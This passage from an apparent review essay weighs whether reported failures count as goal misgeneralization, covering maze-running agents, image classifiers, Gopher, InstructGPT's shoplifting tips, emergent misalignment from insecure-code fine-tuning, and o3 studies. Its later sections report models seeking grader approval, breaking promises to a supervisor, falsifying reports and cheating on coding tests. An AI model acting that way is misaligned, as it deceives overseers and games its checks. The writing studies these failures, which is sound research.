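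A simpler agent from the same project did learn to do the task without a guide. It trained only in a flat world of 16 by 16 metres with four spheres and no obstacles. It learned first to follow the guide, then to remember the route, and finally to test possible orders for itself, after which it scored well with or without a guide. When the team let the world grow as the agent improved, the agent no longer reached the last stage. The team never saw an agent learn to experiment without first learning to follow the guide.

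The simpler agent progressed from following to experimenting, so the agent that followed the anti-expert might do the same with a little further training. But the simpler agent's task was much easier, with no obstacles and a 1 in 3 chance of guessing the order instead of 1 in 12. Nobody has retrained the full agent with bad guides to see how long it takes to stop following them. Shah and colleagues mention that its developers proposed training with a wider range of partners, which would be close to that test.

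The case clearly fits the definition of Langosco and colleagues, since the agent earns a low reward while competently pursuing something else. Under the stricter definition, it resembles the robot vacuum cleaner that sweeps under the table but has never learned to drive on the rug. The agent could have avoided the losses by standing still, which takes no special skill, but that would not have achieved the intended goal, which is what the definition concerns.

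### Levels that separate the two goals

In all four cases, the proxy goal and the intended goal mostly led to the same behaviour in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this precise by classifying levels, which are individual versions of a game. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is *distinguishing* by an amount C if some policy best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible score on the intended goal.

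In Cheese on a Dish, one of their environments, the mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The shortest route to both is the same when the cheese is on the dish. But when they are apart, a mouse that reaches the dish first ends the run without the cheese.

If α is the share of distinguishing levels in training and scores run from 0 to 1, a policy that follows the proxy goal perfectly loses at most α on average, as noted earlier, so training that stops within α of the best score may produce it. The loss in later use can be much larger. Suppose that distinguishing levels then make up a share β, and that the policy gives up the intended goal wherever the two goals conflict. It loses more than C in each of these levels, so

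average score in later use < best possible average − βC

With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.8, the policy is within 0.01 of the best score in training and more than 0.8 short of it afterwards.

The researchers trained mice in 13 by 13 mazes to see how rare the distinguishing levels have to be in practice. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, and also ran 0 and 100% for comparison. Besides Cheese on a Dish, they used a maze where the cheese usually lay in the top left corner, and their own version of Keys and Chests. In their Keys and Chests, levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are approximately non-distinguishing, and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are mostly distinguishing.

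With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the failure persisted in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent it. In the CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to make a large difference.

These thresholds depend on the set-up. In Cheese on a Dish, the network received the dish's position in six input layers and the cheese's in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When the dish also had just one layer, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Longer training helped slightly. With a 0.1% share of distinguishing levels, the failure gradually disappeared after 200 million steps, which fits the theorem, because longer training should bring the policy closer to the best score. With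 lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy, a training method that looks for levels with high regret and uses them more often. Regret is the best possible score on a level minus the score the policy gets. A mouse that runs to the dish and misses the cheese has high regret on levels where the two are apart, so it trains on more of those levels.

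They prove that this works in the ideal case. Some policy is optimal on every level, so it has no regret on any of them. If training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the resulting policy has regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mix of levels it encounters later. The proof assumes that the reward is correct even in rare levels and that the search can find those levels.

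In the corner maze, every version of the method prevented the failure when 1% of training levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed 10%. The strongest version could make altered copies of useful levels and had access to the best possible score for each one. It was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried.

Without that knowledge, the same version did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. It had to estimate the best possible score from the best run so far, but a mouse seldom opens many chests by chance when there are only three. If no run has gone well, a level where the mouse does badly appears to have low regret.

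The successes also show that networks of the same design can learn the intended task, which is evidence about competence. But as with the random coins in CoinRun, they do not test whether a trained network could be quickly tuned to do that task, because these networks were trained on the helpful levels from the beginning.

### Scoring the proxy goal directly

The graph of these thresholds plots only the reward for the intended goal on distinguishing levels, and its caption describes low performance as goal misgeneralization. Low reward alone doesn't establish goal misgeneralization, because a mouse that walked into walls would also score low.

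Better evidence comes from an appendix, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues first checked the mice on non-distinguishing levels. In both cheese environments, scores on these levels were high for every training method and every mix of levels, so the mice had learned to find their way through mazes. The same was true in Keys and Chests, except for mice trained only on levels with many keys and few chests, which had never seen the reverse.

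The researchers then scored the mice on the proxy goal in 256 distinguishing levels. Nobody had trained the mice on this score. A high score shows directly that the mouse kept enough skill to do something demanding, although each version of the score has other possible explanations.

| Environment | Proxy score | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 1 point the first time the mouse reaches the corner | Wandering into the corner, or passing through it on the way to the cheese |
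| Cheese on a Dish | 1 point for reaching the dish | Running into the dish on the way to the cheese |
| Keys and Chests | Average number of keys the mouse is carrying | Picking up keys but failing to reach the chests |

The researchers plot the proxy scores without listing their values, but they report that ordinary training produced high proxy scores on the distinguishing levels in the cases they call goal misgeneralization. Across the mixes and training methods, the proxy score moved in the opposite direction to the intended score. If the mice had been failing through incompetence, both scores should have been low.

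This is stronger evidence than the failure rates for CoinRun, where the researchers measured capability failures and goal misgeneralization on different sets of levels. It is most convincing for Cheese on a Dish, where reaching the dish ends the run. A mouse can't collect both objects, so a high score for the dish means the mouse usually gave up the cheese. In the corner maze, a comparison with mice that pursue the cheese successfully would show how often a mouse reaches the corner for other reasons.

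The measure for Keys and Chests is weaker because the researchers found it difficult to define a proxy goal. They reason that a mouse with more than three keys is carrying too many, since there are at most three chests to open. But a mouse that picks up keys along its way and has trouble reaching the chests would also carry too many, which would be a capability failure.

Their version removes one source of confusion in the original game. The network receives the carried keys in a separate input layer, so it should be less likely to confuse them with keys in the maze. One could distinguish hoarding from trouble with chests by counting how often a mouse that already has a key passes an easily reachable chest to fetch another key.

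## Image classifiers and early language models given the label

Outside reinforcement learning, Shah and colleagues applied the goal misgeneralization label to image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category, and to two language models. These systems date from 2022 or earlier and are far weaker than the language models of 2025 and 2026. It is harder to tell which skills a failing classifier has kept, because it produces only a wrong answer, whereas an observer can watch a CoinRun agent jump over saws on its way past the coin.

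### Rulers, hospitals, smiles and snow

An image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled. Sometimes an irrelevant feature accompanies a category in the training pictures but not in later ones, which researchers call a spurious correlation. Shah and colleagues argue that one can view this problem as goal misgeneralization, and they redescribe four earlier cases that way.

| Pictures | Intended goal | Proxy goal |
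|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Detect tumours | Detect rulers |
| Chest X-rays | Detect pneumonia | Detect the hospital |
| Faces | Detect criminals | Detect smiles |
| Wolves and huskies | Detect wolves | Detect snow |

They list the same retained capability for all four, "image feature detection".

The evidence behind the four rows is very uneven. The ruler case comes from *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page comment on two letters to a dermatology journal. According to Shah and colleagues, the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. So rulers influenced its answers, but it may still have relied mostly on the lesion. "Detect rulers" would be a near-optimal description only if the answers followed the ruler almost every time.

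Two researchers tried to predict criminality from photographs of faces, work that Shah and colleagues do not endorse. The example rests on critics' suggestion that the non-criminals in the dataset may have been smiling while the criminals frowned. The intended goal may also be impossible. If a face carries no information about whether someone is a criminal, no amount of tuning will enable a classifier to predict criminality from one, and the condition of *available competence* fails.

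The wolf detector has the clearest proxy goal, because its makers deliberately trained it to be a bad classifier. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested whether explanations of a classifier's answers help people spot a bad classifier. They trained the detector on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

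Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten of the classifier's answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and only 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using, so even a blatant proxy goal can be hard to recognize from a few answers. After the students saw which parts of each picture had led to the answer, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the background.

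It is doubtful whether this classifier could have done the intended task. It only weighs features from an early layer of a larger network, and such layers respond mostly to edges, colours and simple textures. Telling a wolf from a husky against any background may require features it lacks, just as the flight-booking assistant had no feature for daytime flights. The quick-tuning test is also hard to apply, because it compares tuning with learning from scratch, and this classifier learned from scratch on 20 pictures.

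### What the pneumonia model had learned

The X-ray case has much better data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

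One study trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by source alone would have given 0.861.

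Shah and colleagues interpret this as a model with the goal of detecting the hospital. But the network had clearly also learned something about pneumonia. Knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank images from a single hospital, yet the network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. Networks trained on only one of these sources scored about the same on that source (0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for NIH). On the Indiana images, the jointly trained network did at least as well as the other two, which scored 0.756 and 0.725.

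The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore looks mostly like the result of the network no longer being able to raise its score by distinguishing a hospital with many cases from one with few. It still detected pneumonia in Indiana about as well as any of the other networks, so "detect the hospital" describes only part of what it did. Some of its success within a hospital may also have come from irrelevant clues. At Mount Sinai, another network distinguished emergency X-rays from those taken on the wards without error, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia.

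In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues changed only how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two sources. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5% of all patients had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
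| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did equally well in both tests when an image's source did not help predict pneumonia. The more predictive the source was, the better the network did on images from its training sources and the worse it tended to do on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the source to predict pneumonia.

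The lower scores in Indiana can also support the label of capability failure. A network that can score well by detecting the source of an image is less likely to learn what pneumonia looks like, so it may lack the skill it needs in Indiana. The scores are too uncertain to show which label is right, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the first and third rows, 0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819, overlap.

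### What a capability failure would be

"Image feature detection" is so broad that a classifier keeps this skill as long as its answers depend on anything in the picture, so almost any systematic error would count as goal misgeneralization. A narrower skill, such as telling a tumour from a harmless mole when there is no ruler in the picture, would make it easier to separate goal misgeneralization from capability failure. But a classifier that relies on rulers may never have had that skill, in which case its error is a capability failure.

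Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization and capability failure are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, the training on labelled examples that produces most classifiers. They mention adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes, often invisible to people, that make a network give a completely different answer. These errors look like capability failures, but the changes may alter patterns that do predict the category in the training pictures, in which case the network is competently detecting something people can't see.

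The rough division for games, between understanding the environment and understanding the reward, is hard to apply to a classifier. A classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture, and it only has to learn which pictures get which label. If it learns the wrong rule, one can describe the error either as aiming at the wrong category or as being bad at recognizing the right one.

An experiment could still narrow the choice between goal misgeneralization and capability failure. For skin lesions, a researcher could test the classifier on pictures of tumours and harmless moles, each with and without a ruler, and see which feature its answers follow. If they follow neither, that would indicate a capability failure. If they follow the ruler, the researcher could retrain only the network's last layer on a few pictures without rulers, and compare it with a new network trained on the same pictures.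 If the retrained network did much better, that would show that the original already contained the information needed to detect tumours. Shah and colleagues report no such test for any of the four classifiers.

Later work on skin lesions has come closer to fixing the problem than to running this test. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Nauta and colleagues studied a classifier that gave unreliable answers because some pictures contained colour calibration charts. According to the editorial *Special Issue on “Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis Using Machine Learning Approaches”*, they largely removed the problem by inserting charts into all the pictures, so that the presence of a chart no longer distinguished them. Nauta and colleagues call the problem shortcut learning, a term that does not require them to say what the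 classifier's goal was.

### Shortcut learning as a rival description

The term "shortcut" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort the rules a network could learn into nested groups. Some rules work on the training data, some of those also work on new data of the same kind, and some of those still work on data of a different kind. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on new data of the same kind but fails on data of a different kind, while the intended rule works in all three cases.

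To illustrate this, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used the shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or the location, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that people wanted it to use the shape. It learned the location, and did no better than chance once stars and moons could appear in any corner.

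Geirhos and colleagues describe such errors as a failure to generalize in the intended direction, rather than a failure to generalize at all. Their definition is close to that of goal misgeneralization but leaves out two of the five conditions. It doesn't require an attributable goal or a network that could soon learn the intended rule. All four classifiers can therefore be examples of shortcut learning even if some of them lacked the necessary skill. Shortcut learning also covers agents that exploit a badly written reward, such as a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing.

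The word "goal" seems to add nothing to a description of a classifier. "It uses snow to decide" and "its goal is to detect snow" predict the same answers. A goal predicts more for the CoinRun agent, because "move right" implies that the agent will find a way round new obstacles. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology, advising researchers not to credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its success. It seems reasonable to be equally cautious about crediting a network with goals.

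Shah and colleagues can reply that they never claimed more for their definition, and that the wolf detector does detect snow well. The label "goal misgeneralization" also draws attention to whether the system could have done what its designers wanted, which the term "spurious correlation" leaves open.

Other research suggests that a model may take a shortcut even when it is able to learn the intended feature. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied easy-to-learn tasks, where one would expect a model to use the intended feature, and found that simple classifiers still came to rely on spurious features. The researchers traced this to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that a spurious correlation creates in the training data. Such results make *available competence* plausible for some classifiers,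 although each classifier would still need its own test.

It is also unclear which new pictures a classifier should handle. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that if a correlation had to hold in every possible dataset, every correlation would be spurious. Researchers have to choose how widely it must hold, since a correlation that holds in another city may fail on another continent. Whether a classifier has misgeneralized can depend on that choice.

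### Gopher asks what 6 is

The next case is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Shah and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and put ten worked examples in the model's prompt. They treat these examples as its training data. In each one, a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as 8 − j + k. The computer requests j and then k, receives the values −4 and −5, and gives the answer, 7. All values lie between −9 and 9.

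They then gave Gopher expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. At each point in the dialogue, they measured the probability that the model would continue with a question ("What's …") or an answer ("The answer is …"). The ideal model would produce one question for each unknown and then the answer. By this measure, Gopher generalized correctly to one and three unknowns, but it also produced a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6" it gave the answer, 8. The paper presents the probabilities in a graph, and Shah and colleagues write in their summary for DeepMind that the model always asks at least one question before answering.

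This measure covers only how each reply begins, so it can't show whether the answers were right. The paper also prints 12 randomly sampled dialogues, which give some idea of how accurate the answers were.

| Unknowns | Dialogues | Questions asked in each | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Gopher got five of the 12 sums wrong, including all three with three unknowns. For −7 + l − c − y, with values of 2, 1 and 5, it answered −2 instead of −11. It asked the right questions in these cases, so apparently only its arithmetic failed to generalize. Twelve dialogues are too few to estimate an error rate, but the experiment seems to include ordinary capability failures as well as redundant questions. Shah and colleagues list "performing arithmetic" among the retained capabilities, which fits the sums without unknowns much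 better than the longest ones.

Gopher could probably have answered those easiest sums at once, since being told that 6 is 6 gave it no new information and it then got all three right. A direct test would be to change the prompt, for example by adding one worked example without unknowns, and see whether the redundant question disappears. The paper reports no such attempt, although prompting is the simplest form of tuning that the definition allows.

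### A goal, a copied pattern or a misread instruction

Shah and colleagues describe the proxy goal as asking at least one question and then computing the answer. This goal fits the dialogues without unknowns perfectly, and it also fits all ten worked examples, because each contained questions.

Gopher could instead have been copying a pattern. In every example, the computer's first reply to an expression began with "What's", and a language model's basic skill is continuing a text the way it started. But Gopher didn't copy the whole pattern, because every example contained two questions, and it asked one question when there was one unknown and three when there were three. At most, it copied the first step and then worked out what was still missing.

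Gopher seems to have given more weight to the ten examples in its prompt than to the sentence above them, which allowed for expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and so covered 6 + 2. If Gopher had instead taken the numbers themselves to be unknown, "What's 6?" would have been a sensible response to the prompt's instruction that the computer "asks for the values of any unknown variables". But it should then also have asked for the 2 in 6 + 2 and the −1 in −1 + g, where it asked only for g.

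A goal of asking questions is harder to distinguish from copying the first step of the examples, because both predict a single redundant question. A researcher could change the examples so that the computer begins with something else, such as a greeting or a repetition of the expression. If Gopher copied any opening just as readily, a goal of asking questions would add nothing to the explanation. Putting the same sums in a different format would also help, because a model that had only copied the first step would have no "What's" to continue from.

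Shah and colleagues' definition requires only behaviour that fits a goal, so the label doesn't depend on the outcome. The outcome would matter for predictions, because a model with the goal of getting information might look for other ways to get it, while one that had copied an opening line probably wouldn't.

### InstructGPT and the shoplifting question

Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT only as a "possible" example. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave suggestions that included using less busy areas of the shop, switching bar codes and bribing an employee. GPT-3 responded to the same question with more questions, such as how to get out of paying for a car.

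InstructGPT was clearly capable, since it understood the question and gave a fluent, relevant answer, which GPT-3 did not. Shah and colleagues speculate that the fine-tuning included few harmful questions. If so, "give an informative answer" would have earned nearly the same reward as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful", and the difference between the two goals would have mattered only later.

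But the feedback may not have been correct. During training, the developers told the labellers, who compared the model's answers, to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. A labeller following this instruction might well have preferred the shoplifting tips to a refusal. The model would then have done what its training rewarded, which is specification gaming.

One of InstructGPT's developers told Shah and colleagues that the rewards for such answers were probably quite noisy, because only some labellers would have preferred the harmful answer. This was a guess, and Shah and colleagues consider the case unresolved. The guess also casts some doubt on whether there was a distribution shift, because if labellers did rate answers to harmful questions during training, such questions were not entirely new to the model.

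The missing evidence is a record of which responses the labellers compared and which they preferred. If they saw the tips next to a polite refusal and mostly picked the refusal, the feedback was correct and the case for goal misgeneralization is strong. If they mostly picked the tips, that case fails, however competent the model was. If they were never shown a refusal, one would have to ask which response they would have preferred.

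The fix also depends on whether the labellers would have marked the tips down. If they would have, training on more harmful questions should help. But if their instructions put helpfulness first, the same questions could teach the model to give such advice more reliably.

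## Recent language models in experiments and incident reports

Gopher got simple sums wrong, but the language models of 2025 and 2026 can work on a software task for many hours, so researchers seldom doubt that a misbehaving model has kept its skills. It is harder to tell whether the training feedback was correct, and whether the model had a wrong goal, held a false belief or did not try. Most researchers who study these failures use other names for them, and one group argues that "goal misgeneralization" does not fit its findings.

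### A model that learned to answer A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) calls its own experiment a language-model instance of goal misgeneralization. The model trained on multiple-choice questions where the correct option was A. The feedback was accurate, but it fitted both "choose the right answer" and "choose the option in position A". The trained model chose by position, and its behaviour also shifted on kinds of data it had never trained on.

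The feedback is as clearly correct here as in CoinRun, but the case for attributing a goal is much weaker. The CoinRun agent has to dodge saws and monsters to reach the right-hand end of the level, while a one-line script can answer A every time without reading the question. Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task, and under Langosco and colleagues' definition, a fixed response like this looks more like the behavior of a device than of an agent.

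The model's written reasoning might involve a more demanding task. In an earlier experiment, which the paper calls its closest precedent, researchers reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the answer was always A. Models then justified A in their written reasoning without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. Arguing plausibly for a wrong option takes skill, so "make a case for A" would be a better candidate for a goal than "answer A".

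The precedent also shows why competence is often easier to establish in language models than in game agents. Those models answered more of the questions when the examples had a normal order, so changing the prompt was enough to restore the skill. When a model fails after fine-tuning, researchers can also test the version from before fine-tuning. The CoinRun agent has no such earlier version, because it learned to jump and to ignore the coin in the same training.

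### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that briefly training language models on one narrow task made them behave harmfully in unrelated areas. They call this emergent misalignment and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, in which, as they describe it, a model optimizes for some goal. They consider the harmful behaviour in their own models diffuse and not directed at any goal.

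Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw but did not mention it. As they expected, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, some praising Nazi ideology or recommending crimes, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

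Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The code was identical, so something else in the examples must matter. Betley and colleagues suggest it is the intent the examples imply.

Whether the feedback was correct depends on what the intended goal was. If the goal was a helpful assistant, every training example was bad and the feedback condition is not met. But the researchers wanted the model to write insecure code and expected it to learn only that. By this standard, the examples were correct and only the spread to other topics was unintended. Friedl and colleagues' definition seems to allow this reading, since it uses the training objective as its standard whether or not that objective is good. However, the code examples provide no score for an answer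 about marriage, just as a reward for reaching yellow lines provided no score for reaching a yellow gem.

*Retained skill* is likely, but the published rates are poor evidence for it. GPT-4o graded every answer for coherence from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded answers that scored below 50, according to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The remaining answers are coherent because of this filter. A count of the discarded ones would show how often the fine-tuning had damaged the model's abilities. This could matter for some versions of the effect. Betley and colleagues mention another group that fine-tuned models on incorrect answers written by people and found broad misalignment strongly correlated with incoherence.

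The *attributable goal* is the hardest condition to meet. A model that aimed to do harm should give harmful answers far more than a fifth of the time, unless it was hiding its aim. The rate also rose when the researchers asked for answers as code, which resembled the training examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, and reports that a model's internal activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. A general goal of doing harm does not explain the unevenness or the link to earlier activations.

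The referees for the *Nature* article disagreed about the label, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. One found the relation to goal misgeneralization unclear at first, reasoning that any goal has to carry over to new situations, so almost any misaligned goal might count as emergent misalignment. The authors' reply satisfied this referee. Another remained "not fully convinced", arguing that the model infers a hidden objective from the code and applies it in ordinary conversation. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also groups emergent misalignment and goal misgeneralization together, as "unintended misgeneralization".

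The experiment in which the user asks for insecure code gives the second referee some support, because it suggests that implied intent matters. But under the 2022 definitions, an inferred objective counts as a goal only if it describes the behaviour well, and "be malicious" describes about one in five of GPT-4o's answers to these questions.

*Available competence* is often missing from the evidence on game agents, but it is clear here because GPT-4o answered the same questions acceptably before the fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues also report another group's finding that a little further training on harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from a single unrelated field. That is close to the quick-tuning test in Shah and colleagues' definition. Emergent misalignment therefore meets the condition that separates the two 2022 definitions, but lacks the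 clear goal that both require.

### Consistent and incoherent errors

A model that misbehaves one time in five raises the question of how regular a failure has to be before it is reasonable to speak of a goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, propose a way to measure this. They want to know whether advanced AI will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. Instead of goal misgeneralization and capability failure, they use the statistical terms bias and variance:

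error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around their average. To estimate them, Hägele and colleagues usually asked the same model each question at least 30 times. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means all its error comes from variance.

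To apply the formula to a case with two outcomes, suppose a model misbehaves with probability p where it never should, and each instance counts as an error of 1. The average error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is 1 − p. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, so its error-incoherence would be 0.8 if the rate were the same for every question. If it always gave misaligned answers to a fifth of the questions and never to the rest, the average would still be 20%, but the error-incoherence would be 0. Because emergent misalignment varies across questions, the average rate alone is not enough to calculate its error-incoherence.

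Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires, though not every model on every task. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Hard questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent ones on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy.

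Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They found further support in an artificial task, training networks of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The larger networks had learned where to go better than how to get there reliably, which is the reverse of goal misgeneralization. However, the training had only one objective and no proxy the networks could have learned instead.

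Consistent error is also weaker evidence of a goal than the comparison suggests. A model that has learned a wrong boiling point will repeat it every time. All of its error is bias, but a lack of knowledge explains the mistake without an unintended goal.

A tester can also make the opposite mistake and read a consistent pattern as random error. Suppose the tester shuffles the options before each attempt and records the content of the option chosen. A model that always answers A will appear to guess at random, because the content of A keeps changing. The pattern shows only if the tester records the position, so the tester must already suspect that position is the proxy. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that bias has no meaning without a known target. For open-ended safety questions, they measured only how much the answers varied.

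Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two parts. The first is the average gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the second is the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. Goal misgeneralization would fall under the first part, along with mistakes like the one about the boiling point, and specification gaming would fall under the second. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate in capable models with badly specified objectives.

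None of the language models in the study learned a task from known feedback and then failed under an identified distribution shift, so the five conditions cannot all apply. The study is useful as a measure for other cases, and it also suggests a simple check. Averaging several attempts reduces scatter but not bias, so a failure that persists after averaging is at least a candidate for goal misgeneralization. When the researchers averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to group size, as theory predicts.

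### Teaching o3 that its grader wants something else

Regular behaviour is better evidence of a goal if it changes as predicted when someone moves the goal, as when a robot vacuum cleaner follows the kitchen table after someone moves it into the bedroom. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on OpenAI's o3 to look for reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output. Højmark and colleagues mention the CoinRun agent and the pneumonia classifier as earlier examples of right outputs for wrong reasons, and treat the grader's approval as another possible proxy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly notes that reward tampering, where an AI interferes with its own reward, can be seen as a kind of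 goal misgeneralization.

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves like one that shares the developers' aims. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning copies of o3 on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in another's, these preferences are reversed. None of the documents showed an AI acting on this information, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate.

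The documents had to describe both parties' preferences. In earlier trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's preference might have been trying to please its users.

In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The researchers counted how often it broke the promise. They tested an early and a late version of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

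| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same growth, as did tests of coding style in which the grader and another party preferred, for example, different quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the influence of the grader's preference increased during training. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training, so training had not simply made o3 more responsive to whatever it read in the documents.

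Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose goals they knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership, and the method mostly identified the right party. But the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

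This is unusually good evidence for an *attributable goal*, because the researchers named the proxy in advance, changed it, and saw the late version's behaviour change with it. However, a copy may remember the grader's preference and forget the leadership's, in which case it isn't knowingly choosing between them. This happens in a printed transcript about quotation marks. In another, the model recalls both preferences and breaks its promise anyway. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so the examples do not show how common either pattern is. The test also compares the grader's influence only with that of the other parties included, and some other influence on the model might be stronger.

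The late version kept its skills, since it could finish the task by breaking its promise. It also had *available competence*, since keeping a promise takes little skill and it did so in 91% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

It is less certain that o3 received *correct feedback*. If its graders sometimes rewarded tricks that the developers did not want, attending to the grader earned more reward than doing the intended task, and part of the result is specification gaming. If the graders were always right, the case fits goal misgeneralization well. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both possibilities.

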